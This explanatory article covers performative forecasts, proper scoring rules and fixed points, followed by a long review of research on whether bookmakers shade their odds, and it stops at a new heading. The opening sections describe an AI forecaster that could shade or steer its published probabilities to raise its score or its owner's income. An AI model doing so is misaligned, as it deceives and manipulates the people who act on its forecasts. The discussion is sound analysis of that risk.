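# When an AI forecaster's published probabilities are shaped by how people will react

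## What happens when a forecast can change the event it is about?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails this year. Weather services, economists, prediction markets and, increasingly, AI systems publish these forecasts, and people act on them. Often their actions don't affect the event, as when people carry umbrellas because rain is forecast. But savers who read that their bank may fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Researchers call a forecast *performative* when publishing it changes the chance of the event it is about.

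Economists have argued about performative forecasts since the 1920s. In AI safety the subject came up by way of the "oracle", a proposed kind of AI system that makes forecasts about the world but does not pursue goals of its own, and that might be safer for that reason. Its forecasts could still move the world, though. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of an AI that predicts stock prices: people buy or sell on the strength of a prediction, and their trades help to decide whether it comes true. If some reactions suit the forecaster better than others, because of how its developers score it or how its owner earns money, it may have reason to publish a number it does not believe. (Talk of what an AI "believes" is itself an assumption. Oesterheld and colleagues make it openly: they suppose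 that the system has explicit probabilities, with which one could in principle compare its reports.)

### Grading a probability

A single forecast of 70% is hard to fault, because it is compatible with the event either happening or not. With many forecasts, we can check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this as the condition that any valid probability forecast has to meet. But a forecaster can easily meet this condition without being useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who publishes 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry a coat.

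The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, grades each forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Now take a forecaster who believes that the chance is 0.7, and work out the score it should expect from different announcements. Publishing 0.7 gives 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Publishing 0.9, perhaps to look bold, gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Retreating to 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, if q is the chance the forecaster believes in and r is the probability it publishes,

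expected Brier score = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (r − q)² penalizes the distance between report and belief, and it is zero only when r = q. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on r. So the forecaster does best by publishing what it believes. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than one's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Developers of large language models use the logarithmic score, with its sign reversed, as the training loss.

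The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on this problem in 1956. McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik: someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that came, and needs a payment rule under which he will reveal his actual subjective probabilities. The 1956 paper listed its assumptions, and Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the relevant one: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is whoever pays for the forecast.)

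The assumption is harmless for weather forecasts. In the formula above, it means that q stays fixed as the forecaster considers different values of r. Without it, q depends on r, so the term q(1 − q) also changes with the report. A score for accuracy can therefore reward a false report.

### The response function

Suppose that a regional news service runs an AI forecaster, and that the forecaster publishes a probability r that a town's petrol stations will run dry within the week. Deliveries have been patchy, so the danger is real. But a warning also sends drivers out to fill their tanks, and the graver the warning, the more of them go. Let the actual chance, once r is out, be

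f(r) = 0.49 + 0.3r.

The rule f is the *response function*. If the forecaster publishes 0, the stations run dry with a chance of 49%, and every ten points on the warning add three points to the danger. A forecast of 0.5 produces a chance of 0.64, so it was too low. A forecast of 0.9 produces 0.76, so it was too high. To find a number that is still correct after publication, set r = 0.49 + 0.3r, which gives 0.7r = 0.49 and r = 0.7. Such a number is a *fixed point* of f, and here 0.7 is the only one. (Research on machine learning has a close relative of the idea, performative stability.)

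The chance is 0.49 when the town has just read a forecast of zero, so we can't treat 0.49 as the "real" chance and attribute anything higher to panic. The chance could be different if the town had read no forecast, since a forecast of zero might calm people who were already nervous, and f doesn't cover that case. If a forecaster publishes 0.49, the chance rises to about 0.64, and a forecaster that knows f can predict this. An *honest report* is therefore a published probability equal to what the forecaster believes the chance will be after publication. In the petrol town, the honest report is 0.7.

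Oesterheld and colleagues defend this standard on practical grounds. Readers can plan by a forecast if the published probability matches the resulting chance, but they can conclude nothing useful from it if the two can differ widely. They also grant that the standard falls short of the ideal. Ideally, a very capable forecaster would not reason about its influence on the world at all or, failing that, would choose good fixed points over bad ones. In their model, the forecaster knows f but the person asking for the forecast does not, so a reader in the petrol town who sees "90%" has no formula for correcting it.

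### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast makes itself correct, and a self-defeating one makes itself incorrect. Most real forecasts do this only to a degree, which the slope of f measures. In the petrol town, f rises with r, so raising the forecast also raises the chance of the event, but by a smaller amount. If the warning had no influence and the chance stayed at 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 would be 20 points too high. With panic buying, the same forecast raises the chance to 0.76, so it is 14 points too high.

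With traffic, by contrast, a higher forecast can lower the chance of the event. Suppose the chance of a jam on a certain road is 0.9 − 0.5r, where r is the published forecast, because drivers who read that a jam is likely take another route. Publishing 0.9 then lowers the chance to 0.45, so the forecast is far too high. But 0.6 is a fixed point, because the chance is 0.6 when that forecast is published. A correct forecast can therefore still exist when the public reacts against forecasts, even though most forecasts would be wrong.

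*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference in slope to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a jam. Pre-election polls can reach both kinds, with some voters shifting towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) and others towards the trailing party (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues) notes that published work disagrees about the strength of each effect, so even the sign of the slope can be in doubt.

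### Does a correct public forecast always exist?

According to Perdomo, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are in general impossible, because a public prediction can negate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, answered him using the same result from topology.

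Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for a commodity. After a price forecast P is published, suppliers adjust their expectations and output, and the resulting market price is p = R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. According to Palacio-Vera's account of the two papers, such a forecast exists if the variables are bounded and the functions connecting them are continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

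The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous rule assigns to every point of a solid shape without holes, such as a disc or a ball, some point of the same shape, then it assigns at least one point to itself. For a single probability, a drawing is enough to show this. The drawing is a square with the published probability along the bottom, the resulting chance up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve of f cannot start below the diagonal at the left edge, because no chance is less than 0, and it cannot end above the diagonal at the right edge, because no chance exceeds 1. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The petrol line starts 0.49 above the diagonal, crosses it at 0.7, and ends 0.21 below it.

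Even when a correct number exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the petrol town, the honest report depends on the news service's reputation, even with the same lorries and the same tanks. If drivers ignored the service altogether, f would be flat at 0.49 and the honest report would be 0.49. If they reacted half as strongly as supposed, f would be 0.49 + 0.15r and the honest report would be about 0.58. At full strength, the honest report is 0.7.

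Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes the requirement in settings where people revise their expectations after each miss. If enough of them are hermits, a forecaster who can predict correctly in private can also do so in public without knowing how much people believe the forecast. If everybody is a tracker, credibility becomes the main obstacle. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

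Continuity is the condition most likely to fail in practice, since authorities often act at thresholds. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half is then followed by few cases, and any forecast of one half or less is followed by many. The curve stays at 1 up to one half, then drops straight to 0 without touching the diagonal, so any probability the forecaster publishes will be wrong.

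The example depends on the forecaster knowing exactly where the threshold lies. Suppose the forecaster knows only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6, with each value equally likely. As the published forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the forecaster's probability of many cases falls steadily from 1 to 0. At 0.5 the two are equal, so the forecaster can honestly report 0.5.

Perdomo offers another solution, which is to randomise the announcements. In the Covid-19 example, if a forecaster publishes 0.50 on half of all occasions and 0.51 on the other half, there will be many cases half of the time. Its average forecast closely matches the frequency of outcomes, although every individual forecast is badly off. Perdomo proves more generally that an efficient algorithm can find randomised forecasts that pass much stricter calibration tests than this comparison of averages, however people respond to the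 forecasts and even if their response jumps. But forecasts that pass such tests may still explain none of the variation in outcomes, so calibration is weaker evidence of a good forecaster than it appears when forecasts influence outcomes.

There can also be too many correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability r of a run on a bank, with the response function

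f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. A forecaster could announce either a 10% or a 90% chance for the same bank on the same morning and be correct. Both forecasts have the same expected Brier score, since q(1 − q) is 0.09 in each case. Honesty therefore does not determine whether the chance is low or high, which matters most to depositors.

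The petrol town avoids this because its response is mild. If any change in the forecast shifts the event's actual chance by at most a fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is less than 1, there is exactly one fixed point. With f(r) = 0.49 + 0.3r, the fraction is 0.3 and the fixed point is 0.7, so the actual chance is always 30% as far from 0.7 as the published number is.

### Two channels

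The audience can also matter when its reaction affects only the forecaster's income. A bookmaker's odds on a football match don't affect the match, so f is flat, but they do affect how much customers bet on each side and therefore how much the bookmaker earns. Any temptation to shade the odds comes from this effect on earnings, which is the *payoff channel*. The bank run works through the *event channel*, because the forecast changes what depositors do and their withdrawals change the bank's chance of survival.

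The petrol forecaster can illustrate either channel. Suppose drivers never act on its warnings but like to click on alarming ones, and the news service earns its money from advertising. The true chance of a shortage stays at 0.49 whatever the forecaster publishes, but publishing 0.7 brings in more money. Publishing 0.7 would be *shading*, which means publishing a probability that differs from one's belief because of how the audience will react. Here the shading works only through the payoff channel. Now suppose there is no advertising, drivers do panic-buy, and the forecaster's only reward is its Brier score. Then only the event channel is open. If the owner of the news service also holds a stock of petrol to sell in a shortage, both channels are open.

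*Steering* means choosing a report to move the event towards an outcome that gives the forecaster a better score or payoff. It requires the event channel, because the event must respond to the report. A forecaster can sometimes steer with an accurate number, as the newspaper's AI could by choosing 0.9 over 0.1 when either would be correct once published.

The payoff and event channels need different remedies. Rewarding the forecaster only with a proper score removes the payoff channel, because the forecaster no longer gains anything from clicks or stakes. It doesn't remove the event channel, because the score still depends on what the audience does. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in this case, the report with the best expected score is in general not a fixed point.

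### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

This matters only if people have reason to listen to AI forecasters, and until recently few did. The systems now in use are mostly frontier language models inside a "scaffold", which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that takes the model through a long research process. They are usually compared with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records.

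The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi AI's system became the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the autumn scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. On this index, a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50. A forecaster would score 68.9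 by giving 68.9% to events that all happen and 31.1% to events that never do, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

The human side of that comparison dates from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. It bridges the gap with a statistical extrapolation that, by its own account, grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes this old baseline and adds that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. The AI systems may also be relying on market prices, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' work to clients, but the institute itself concedes the problem with the old baseline.

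Tournaments with live human opponents avoid that problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds a seasonal cup open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system came third in the spring of 2026, and that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. An AI later won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville, who works with the company behind the spring entry, still likens such results to exhibition matches.

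FutureEval, also from Metaculus, is a stricter test that pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. A gap within chance does not prove that the teams are equally good. The 95% interval in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, and in the summer four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Together, the three comparisons support rough parity between the best AI systems and very good human forecasters, not a clear AI lead.

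They also measure accuracy mostly where f is close to flat. Good Judgment cites two ForecastBench questions, which asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Publishing a probability doesn't change July's temperature. A good record on such questions is no evidence of how a system would report on a shaky bank or a short supply of petrol. But it gives people a reason to believe the system's forecasts on those subjects too, and f gets steeper as the drivers in the petrol town put more trust in the forecaster.

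## Do bookmakers publish what they believe?

Sports betting shows the payoff channel operating alone. Economists have studied whether bookmakers publish their best estimates or more profitable numbers by comparing what they publish with thousands of results and, in a few cases, with records of what customers bet.

### Point spreads and the commission

The most common bet on the National Football League (NFL), the top American football competition, uses a *point spread*. If the bookmaker posts a spread of 3.5 points, a bet on the favourite wins if the favourite wins by four points or more. Bettors then say that the favourite has *covered* the spread. Otherwise the underdog has covered, and bets on the underdog win. On either side, the customer typically risks $110 to win $100. The extra $10 that losers pay is the bookmaker's commission.

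A bookmaker that offers the same terms on both sides of a spread is therefore, in effect, publishing a 50% probability that the favourite will cover. The spread is honest if the bookmaker believes that probability. If it believes the favourite will cover only 48% of the time, but leaves the spread unchanged because of how customers bet, it is shading the spread.

On the traditional account, a bookmaker doesn't need beliefs about the teams. It looks for the spread that attracts equal money to both sides, uses the losers' stakes to pay the winners, and keeps the commission whatever the result. The spread then reflects what customers think. Humphreys (2010) notes in *Prices, Point Spreads and Profits* that nearly every paper on point spreads in the previous thirty years had assumed some version of this. The economist Steven Levitt gave the rival account in *How Do Markets Function?* (2002).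 He treated bookmakers as firms that maximise expected profit, and argued that they can earn more by risking a loss on individual games and setting the spread against the side that customers like.

Evidence from bookmakers counts against the traditional account that they adjust odds to balance the money. In *The Balanced Book Myth*, the economist Karl Whelan reports that his co-author Tadgh Hegarty, an experienced bookmaker, flatly denied that bookmakers do this. The head of a large Las Vegas sportsbook has called the idea "a little urban legend". Strumpf (2003), in *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, studied the records of six illegal bookmakers in and around New York, most of which Brooklyn prosecutors had seized. One large operation took about half a million dollars in bets a day and often won or lost $100,000 in a day, whereas with balanced books its daily results would hardly have varied.

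But unbalanced books don't prove shading. A bookmaker could post honest spreads, let customers bet as they please, and still earn its commission on average over many games. To tell an honest spread from a shaded one, we also need to know how often the popular side beats the spread.

### When shading pays

Levitt's model shows why. Let w be the chance that a bet on the favourite wins, s the share of the money on the favourite, and v the commission, which is 0.1 on the usual terms. Count bets in units of what a winner collects, so that a loser pays 1 + v. The bookmaker wins the favourite's share of the money when the favourite fails to cover, and the underdog's share when the favourite covers. The fraction of the money it expects to win is

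L = s(1 − w) + (1 − s)w = s + w − 2ws.

It collects 1 + v on that fraction and pays out 1 on the rest, so

expected profit per unit bet = (1 + v)L − (1 − L) = (2 + v)(s + w − 2ws) − 1.

If w = 0.5, the terms in s cancel and the profit is v/2, or 5%, however lopsided the betting is. The profit is also 5% when s = 0.5, however wrong the spread is, because the terms in w cancel. A bookmaker can therefore make 5% by accurately predicting either the game or how its customers will bet.

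To make more, it has to understand both. The same formula can be written as

v/2 + 2(2 + v)(s − 0.5)(0.5 − w),

where the second part is the gain from shading. It is positive only if most of the money is on the side that is less likely to win. With 63% of the money on a favourite that covers 48% of the time, it is 4.2 × 0.13 × 0.02, or about 1.1%, and the total profit is about 6.1%.

This is a gamble on any one game. In the example, the bookmaker gains about 32 units per 100 bet if the favourite fails to cover and loses about 22 if the favourite covers. Over a season of roughly 250 games, Levitt puts the standard deviation of the profit rate at 2.5 percentage points, so the bookmaker would lose money in fewer than one season in a hundred. Over five years, the chance of a loss falls below one in 10,000.

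How far should the bookmaker go? Raising the spread makes it harder for the favourite to cover, which lowers w, but it also sends some customers over to the underdog. Levitt's condition for the most profitable spread is

(1 − 2s) + (1 − 2w)(ds/dw) = 0.

The first term is the effect of changing w if no customers switch, and the second accounts for those who do. At an honest spread, w is 0.5, so the second term is zero. If more than half of the money is on the favourite at that spread, the first term is negative, and the bookmaker gains by lowering w.

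Suppose 67% of the money is on the favourite at the honest spread, and each percentage point the bookmaker takes off w moves two percentage points of the money to the underdog. The money is evenly split when w reaches 41.5%, where the profit is back to 5%. The most profitable spread is halfway between the honest spread and this one, at a w of about 46%, where 58.5% of the money is still on the favourite and the profit is about 6.5%.

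At that spread, however, bets on the underdog win about 54% of the time. A customer who risks 110 to win 100 needs to win 52.4% of the time (110/210) to break even, so anyone who noticed could make money steadily by betting on every underdog. Such bettors may be few at first, but Levitt points out that their bankrolls would grow and their success would attract others. A bookmaker that has to worry about them must keep w above 47.6%, which in this example limits its profit to about 6.2%.

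The distortion is small when measured in points. Humphreys's figures for four NFL seasons imply that final margins scatter around the closing spread with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Near the middle of that distribution, one point of spread changes w by about three percentage points, so a bookmaker can lower w from 50% to 48% by adding about two-thirds of a point. This helps to reconcile shading with an older finding. Humphreys tested whether spreads predict margins without bias and, with one exception, could not reject that hypothesis for any of the four seasons. But a season has only 256 games, so the average error has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and a one-season test could easily miss the shading in Levitt's model.

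### Levitt's evidence

Researchers can easily find old spreads and results, but bookmakers rarely reveal how much customers bet on each side. Levitt obtained the entries to a contest at an online bookmaker during the 2001–02 NFL season. Each of 285 contestants paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread for 17 weeks, and the best record took 60% of the pool. Together they made 19,770 picks on 242 games.

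In the median game, almost two-thirds of the contestants' picks were on one side. The more popular side drew between 50% and 55% of the picks in only a fifth of the games, compared with the nearly two-thirds expected if contestants had picked by tossing coins.

Bookmakers could have predicted the imbalance from facts available beforehand, which suggests that it did not arise because they wanted balance and misjudged their customers. Favourites drew 60.6% of the picks overall, and favourites playing away drew 68.2%. A statistical model that used only the size of the spread, which team was at home, the week and the teams' names accounted for nearly half of the variation in the favourite's share.

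The popular side also won less often, as the profit account predicts:

| Side | Share of picks in its games, 2001–02 | Picks that won, 2001–02 | Games covered, 1980–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting favourite | 68.2% | 47.8% | 46.7% |
| Home favourite | 56.1% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Visiting underdog | 43.9% | 50.4% | 51.2% |
| Home underdog | 31.8% | 57.7% | 53.3% |

(The middle column counts picks and not games, so the figures for the two sides of a game need not add up to 100%.)

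One season is weak evidence about win rates, so Levitt added the last column, which covers almost 5,000 games over 21 seasons. Favourites covered in 48.2% of those games, and reached 50% in only four seasons. Betting against every visiting favourite would have won 53.3% of the time, slightly more than the 52.4% needed to break even. Bookmakers had therefore shaded those games a little further than is safe under the model.

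Levitt estimated what shading was worth by combining the contestants' preferences with the chance that each type of team covers the spread. Bettors with those preferences should win 49.45% of their bets. The bookmaker's gross profit is then 0.5055 × 110 − 0.4945 × 100, or 6.16 per 100 units, which is 23% more than the 5.0 from fair spreads. Levitt published the study as *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* in the *Economic Journal* in 2004. AcaWiki's summary of the article gives the same profit figures and the same counts of entrants, bets and games.

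The 23% is an estimate of expected profit. The contestants actually won 50.1% of the time, so a bookmaker who had taken every pick as a $110 bet would have made about 4.8%, slightly less than with balanced books. According to Levitt, contestants did somewhat better than expected because they tended to agree on the right games, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance. The case for extra profit therefore depends on the 21-season win rates and on the assumption that ordinary customers' tastes throughout those seasons were much like those of the 285 contestants in 2001.

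Shading also requires the bookmaker to know more than its customers, who would otherwise exploit its distorted spreads. Levitt looked for skilled contestants and found none. Those who had done well by a given week did no better than the others afterwards, and contestants' totals for the season resembled the results of coin tosses, although he had to simulate the 18% of picks that they never made. People who bet at distorted spreads are not necessarily foolish, since those who enjoy backing favourites may be willing to pay a little extra to do so.

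### Were the contestants typical bettors?

Paul and Weinbach, in *Does Sportsbook.com Set Pointspreads to Maximize Profits?*, objected that contest entries differ from ordinary bets. Contestants paid a single $250 entry fee, so an extra pick cost them nothing, and many regular bettors stake more than that in a week. Levitt himself had noted that the prizes gave contestants a reason to make unpopular picks.

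Paul and Weinbach answered their own objection with data from Sportsbook.com, a large online bookmaker that published the percentage of dollars bet on each side of every game. Its customers, who were betting real money, preferred favourites, especially visiting ones, as Levitt's contestants had. In the 2006–07 season, a home favourite with a three-point spread attracted about 56% of the money, and a visiting favourite with the same spread about 72%. With a seven-point spread, the figures rose to about 61% and 77%.

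The popular side also did badly. In the 103 games where at least 70% of the money was on the favourite, the underdog covered 66 times, or 64%. Betting $110 on each of those underdogs would have made a profit of $2,530. But underdogs did unusually well that season. In Humphreys's data, favourites covered 42% of the time in 2006, down from 55% in 2005.

Humphreys used betting percentages from four online bookmakers for the seasons from 2005 to 2008. In every season, more than 60% of the bets were on favourites. A bookmaker is sure of a profit only if the favourite's share lies between 47.6% and 52.4%, and about nine games in ten fell outside that range. In Humphreys's simulation, with all bets at the closing spread, the bookmakers' returns were 3.7%, 7.7%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the four seasons, compared with a certain 5% from balanced books.

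Those four returns average about 5.5%, which is in the direction Levitt predicted. Luck could easily explain this, since Levitt estimated that chance alone moves a single season's return by about 2.5 points. Humphreys lacked the dollar amounts, the timing of the bets and separate figures for each bookmaker, and concluded only that unbalanced books can earn more.

Later studies by Paul and Weinbach also found lopsided betting. *NFL bettor biases and price setting* (2011) found it whether betting was measured in dollars or in number of bets. *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* found it at four bookmakers over three seasons. *Revisiting the Balanced Book Hypothesis* (2021) found it again in the 2020 NFL season, when underdogs also covered the spread more often than fair spreads would imply.

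Customers can also bet on whether the total number of points scored in a game will be over or under a posted number. They prefer the over, perhaps because it is more fun to cheer for scoring. At Sportsbook.com, about 63% of the money was on the over in a game with an average total. Yet unders won only 51% of the time in games where at least 55% of the money was on the over, and in 2020 overs and unders won equally often. In Levitt's formula, s − 0.5 is large but 0.5 − w is close to zero, so their product is small. The bookmakers therefore gained little or nothing from their unbalanced books, and their published totals could have been honest.

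Whelan suspects that people make too much of shading in general. DraftKings, the second-largest American sportsbook, now publishes how its customers' money is split, and the split is close to even in almost none of its markets. Whelan argues that the company would never release these figures if they helped customers win. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because Sportsbook.com published similar figures in 2006–07, when betting against its customers would have been very profitable.

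These studies refute the idea that bookmakers balance their books. Their evidence that bookmakers shade is weaker, because win rates are much noisier than betting shares.

### The home-underdog bet stops paying

The largest distortion in Levitt's data was against visiting favourites, and it did not last. Inpredictable's *Home underdogs are no longer a good bet* tracked the pattern beyond the publication of his article. Home underdogs covered the spread in 53.3% of 1,483 games from 1980 to 2001, but in 47.8% of 766 games from 2004 to 2012. The 5.5-point drop is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

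The change would have cost a bookmaker money. If visiting favourites still attracted 68% of the money while covering 52.2% of the time, the profit on those games would be about 3.3% by Levitt's formula, compared with 5% if equal money had been bet on each side.

Consistent with the model, informed bettors may have caused the change. A simple rule that wins 53.3% of the time would attract them, and this one had been available in an economics journal since 2004. But nobody has shown that such bettors removed the distortion, and the pattern had lasted for two decades before it was published. Paul and Weinbach suggest that it survived so long because betting on underdogs can lose money for a whole season even if it is profitable in the long run, and home underdogs did lose heavily in 2005–06. Bookmakers can also refuse any bet, and they set lower limits for customers they suspect of being well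 informed.

Bettors still seem to have the preferences that once distorted spreads, but the distortion seems to have largely gone. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, in *Bettor Biases and the 'Home-Underdog' Bias in the NFL*, find that bettors predictably back the best teams, and a team favoured away from home is usually a good one. Bookmakers now appear to gain only modestly from this preference on spreads. Krieger and Shank (2026), in *Do Sportsbooks Accurately Price Money Line Odds?*, calculate that betting $110 on every NFL favourite loses an average of $4.50 per game, while betting the same amount on every underdog loses $3.11. Ignoring refunds, that gap implies that favourites cover about 49.7% of the time, very close to the 50% expected from an undistorted spread.

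### Soccer odds in two markets

If informed customers limit shading, bookmakers should shade more where they have fewer such customers and less competition. Hegarty and Whelan (2026) tested this in *Market structure and prices in online betting markets* by comparing two kinds of bet on the same set of more than 150,000 European soccer matches.

Retail bookmakers dominate the traditional football bet on a home win, an away win or a draw. They spend heavily on advertising, keep high margins, and restrict or ban customers who win too often. In the other type of bet, the *Asian handicap*, the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score before settling the bets. Most of that business goes to specialists such as Pinnacle, which accept large bets from professionals at low margins and use those bets to improve their odds.

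Soccer odds are closer to explicit probabilities than point spreads are. If a £1 bet pays back £5 including the stake, the bettor breaks even when the chance of winning is 1/5, so the published probability is 20%. The probabilities for all possible results of a match add up to more than 100%, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. A bookmaker that published its beliefs plus a uniform margin would expect to keep the same proportion of every bet.

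Retail bookmakers keep a much larger share of the money staked on unlikely results. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, measured this on an earlier set of 84,230 matches. In the traditional market, bettors lost 17% of the money they staked on the tenth of bets with the longest odds, and 2% on the tenth with the shortest odds. The handicap market has fewer extreme odds, so Hegarty and Whelan also compared bets with similar chances of winning. In the traditional market, bettors lost 9.4% on bets with about a 26% chance and 6.1% on those with about a 48% chance. In the handicap market, they lost 3.5% and 4.1%, with no sign of larger losses on longshots.

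Their explanation starts from disagreement among bettors. Whelan's own summary of the 2026 paper uses a match in which Manchester City have an 80% chance of beating Burnley. Ignoring draws, the fair payouts on a £1 bet are £1.25 for City and £5 for Burnley. A City supporter who puts the team's chance at 90% will accept any payout above £1.11, which is a ninth below the fair one. A Burnley supporter who puts their team's chance at 30% will accept anything above £3.33, which is a third below the fair one. Both supporters overestimate their team's chance by ten percentage points, but the bookmaker can cut the Burnley supporter's payout by a much larger share.

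Customers who back longshots are less sensitive to price. In *Disagreement and Market Structure in Betting Markets*, Hegarty and Whelan (2023) consider a contest in which the favourite has a 70% chance of winning and bettors' estimates of that chance are spread evenly between 60% and 80%. At fair odds, half of the bettors back each side. If the bookmaker cuts both payouts by 10%, only 11% of all bettors still back the favourite, but 33% still back the longshot.

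For a bookmaker with no rivals and no costs, they derive the best odds exactly. If the true chance is p and beliefs are spread evenly from p − σ to p + σ, the most profitable payout on a £1 bet is

O = 1/√(p(p + σ)).

The published probability is then √(p(p + σ)), which lies between the bookmaker's own belief and that of its most optimistic customer. With σ = 0.1, the bookmaker prices an 80% favourite as if its chance were about 85%, and customers who back it lose 6% of their stake on average. The bookmaker prices a 20% longshot as if its chance were about 24%, and customers who back it lose 18% on average.

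Competition removes this gap. If one bookmaker offers £4.08 on a longshot with a fair payout of £5, another can offer £4.50, take its customers and still make money. Rivals keep undercutting each other until every bet carries the same margin and the odds no longer depend on how much bettors disagree.

Another possible explanation is that bettors enjoy long odds and will pay for the excitement. Hegarty and Whelan mention a study of American sports by Moskowitz and Vasudevan that favours it. Draws help to distinguish the two explanations because, in an even match, supporters disagree about which team will win but hold similar views on the chance of a draw. Theories of risk-taking treat a draw like any other long-odds bet, whereas Hegarty and Whelan's disagreement model predicts unusually low losses on draws in even matches. They report that the data confirm this prediction.

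The comparison can't fully separate the effects of competition and clientele, because the handicap market has both more competition and more professional customers. But it does make ignorance an unlikely cause of the distorted odds, since specialist bookmakers sell their probability estimates to retail ones, so the retailers can obtain better numbers than they publish. Whelan adds in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds* that a single bookmaker can price the same game differently depending on the type of bet and the customers it attracts.

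Bookmakers don't always shade their odds in the same direction. Krieger and Shank also looked at NFL bets on which team will win, without a spread. Betting $110 on every favourite lost an average of $4.53 per game, while betting $110 on every underdog lost less than a cent. This is the opposite of the soccer pattern and of what Moskowitz and Vasudevan found in American sports. We therefore can't assume that a bookmaker's odds always overstate a longshot's chances, because the distortion depends on which bets its customers will accept on bad terms.

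How far a bookmaker's odds can depart from its beliefs depends on whether its customers can go elsewhere and whether anyone can profit from correcting the price. Both checks are weak in retail soccer betting. Bookmakers ban customers who hunt for the best odds, and most ordinary bettors either haven't heard of specialist bookmakers or find them too much trouble to use, because the specialists lack licences in much of Europe.

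Strumpf found the same limits among illegal bookmakers in New York. Their odds followed the legal market in Las Vegas almost exactly, because a customer who saw a distorted price could bet on the other side. However, they offered worse odds on home-town teams, and the larger operations also quoted different odds to different customers. Loyal supporters of the New York Yankees, a baseball team, paid an extra 4.2 cents for each dollar they bet. The bookmakers knew from past bets that these customers would never bet against the Yankees. Similarly, readers of an ordinary forecast usually have no way to bet against it.

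## What would tempt an AI forecaster, or its owner, to shade a probability?

A bookmaker can profit from shading its odds if its income depends on how customers react, it knows their habits, it can absorb losses on individual games, and customers can't easily go elsewhere or bet against its mistakes. AI forecasters and the companies that run them meet some of these conditions better than bookmakers do, and others less well.

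### How far the bookmaker comparison holds

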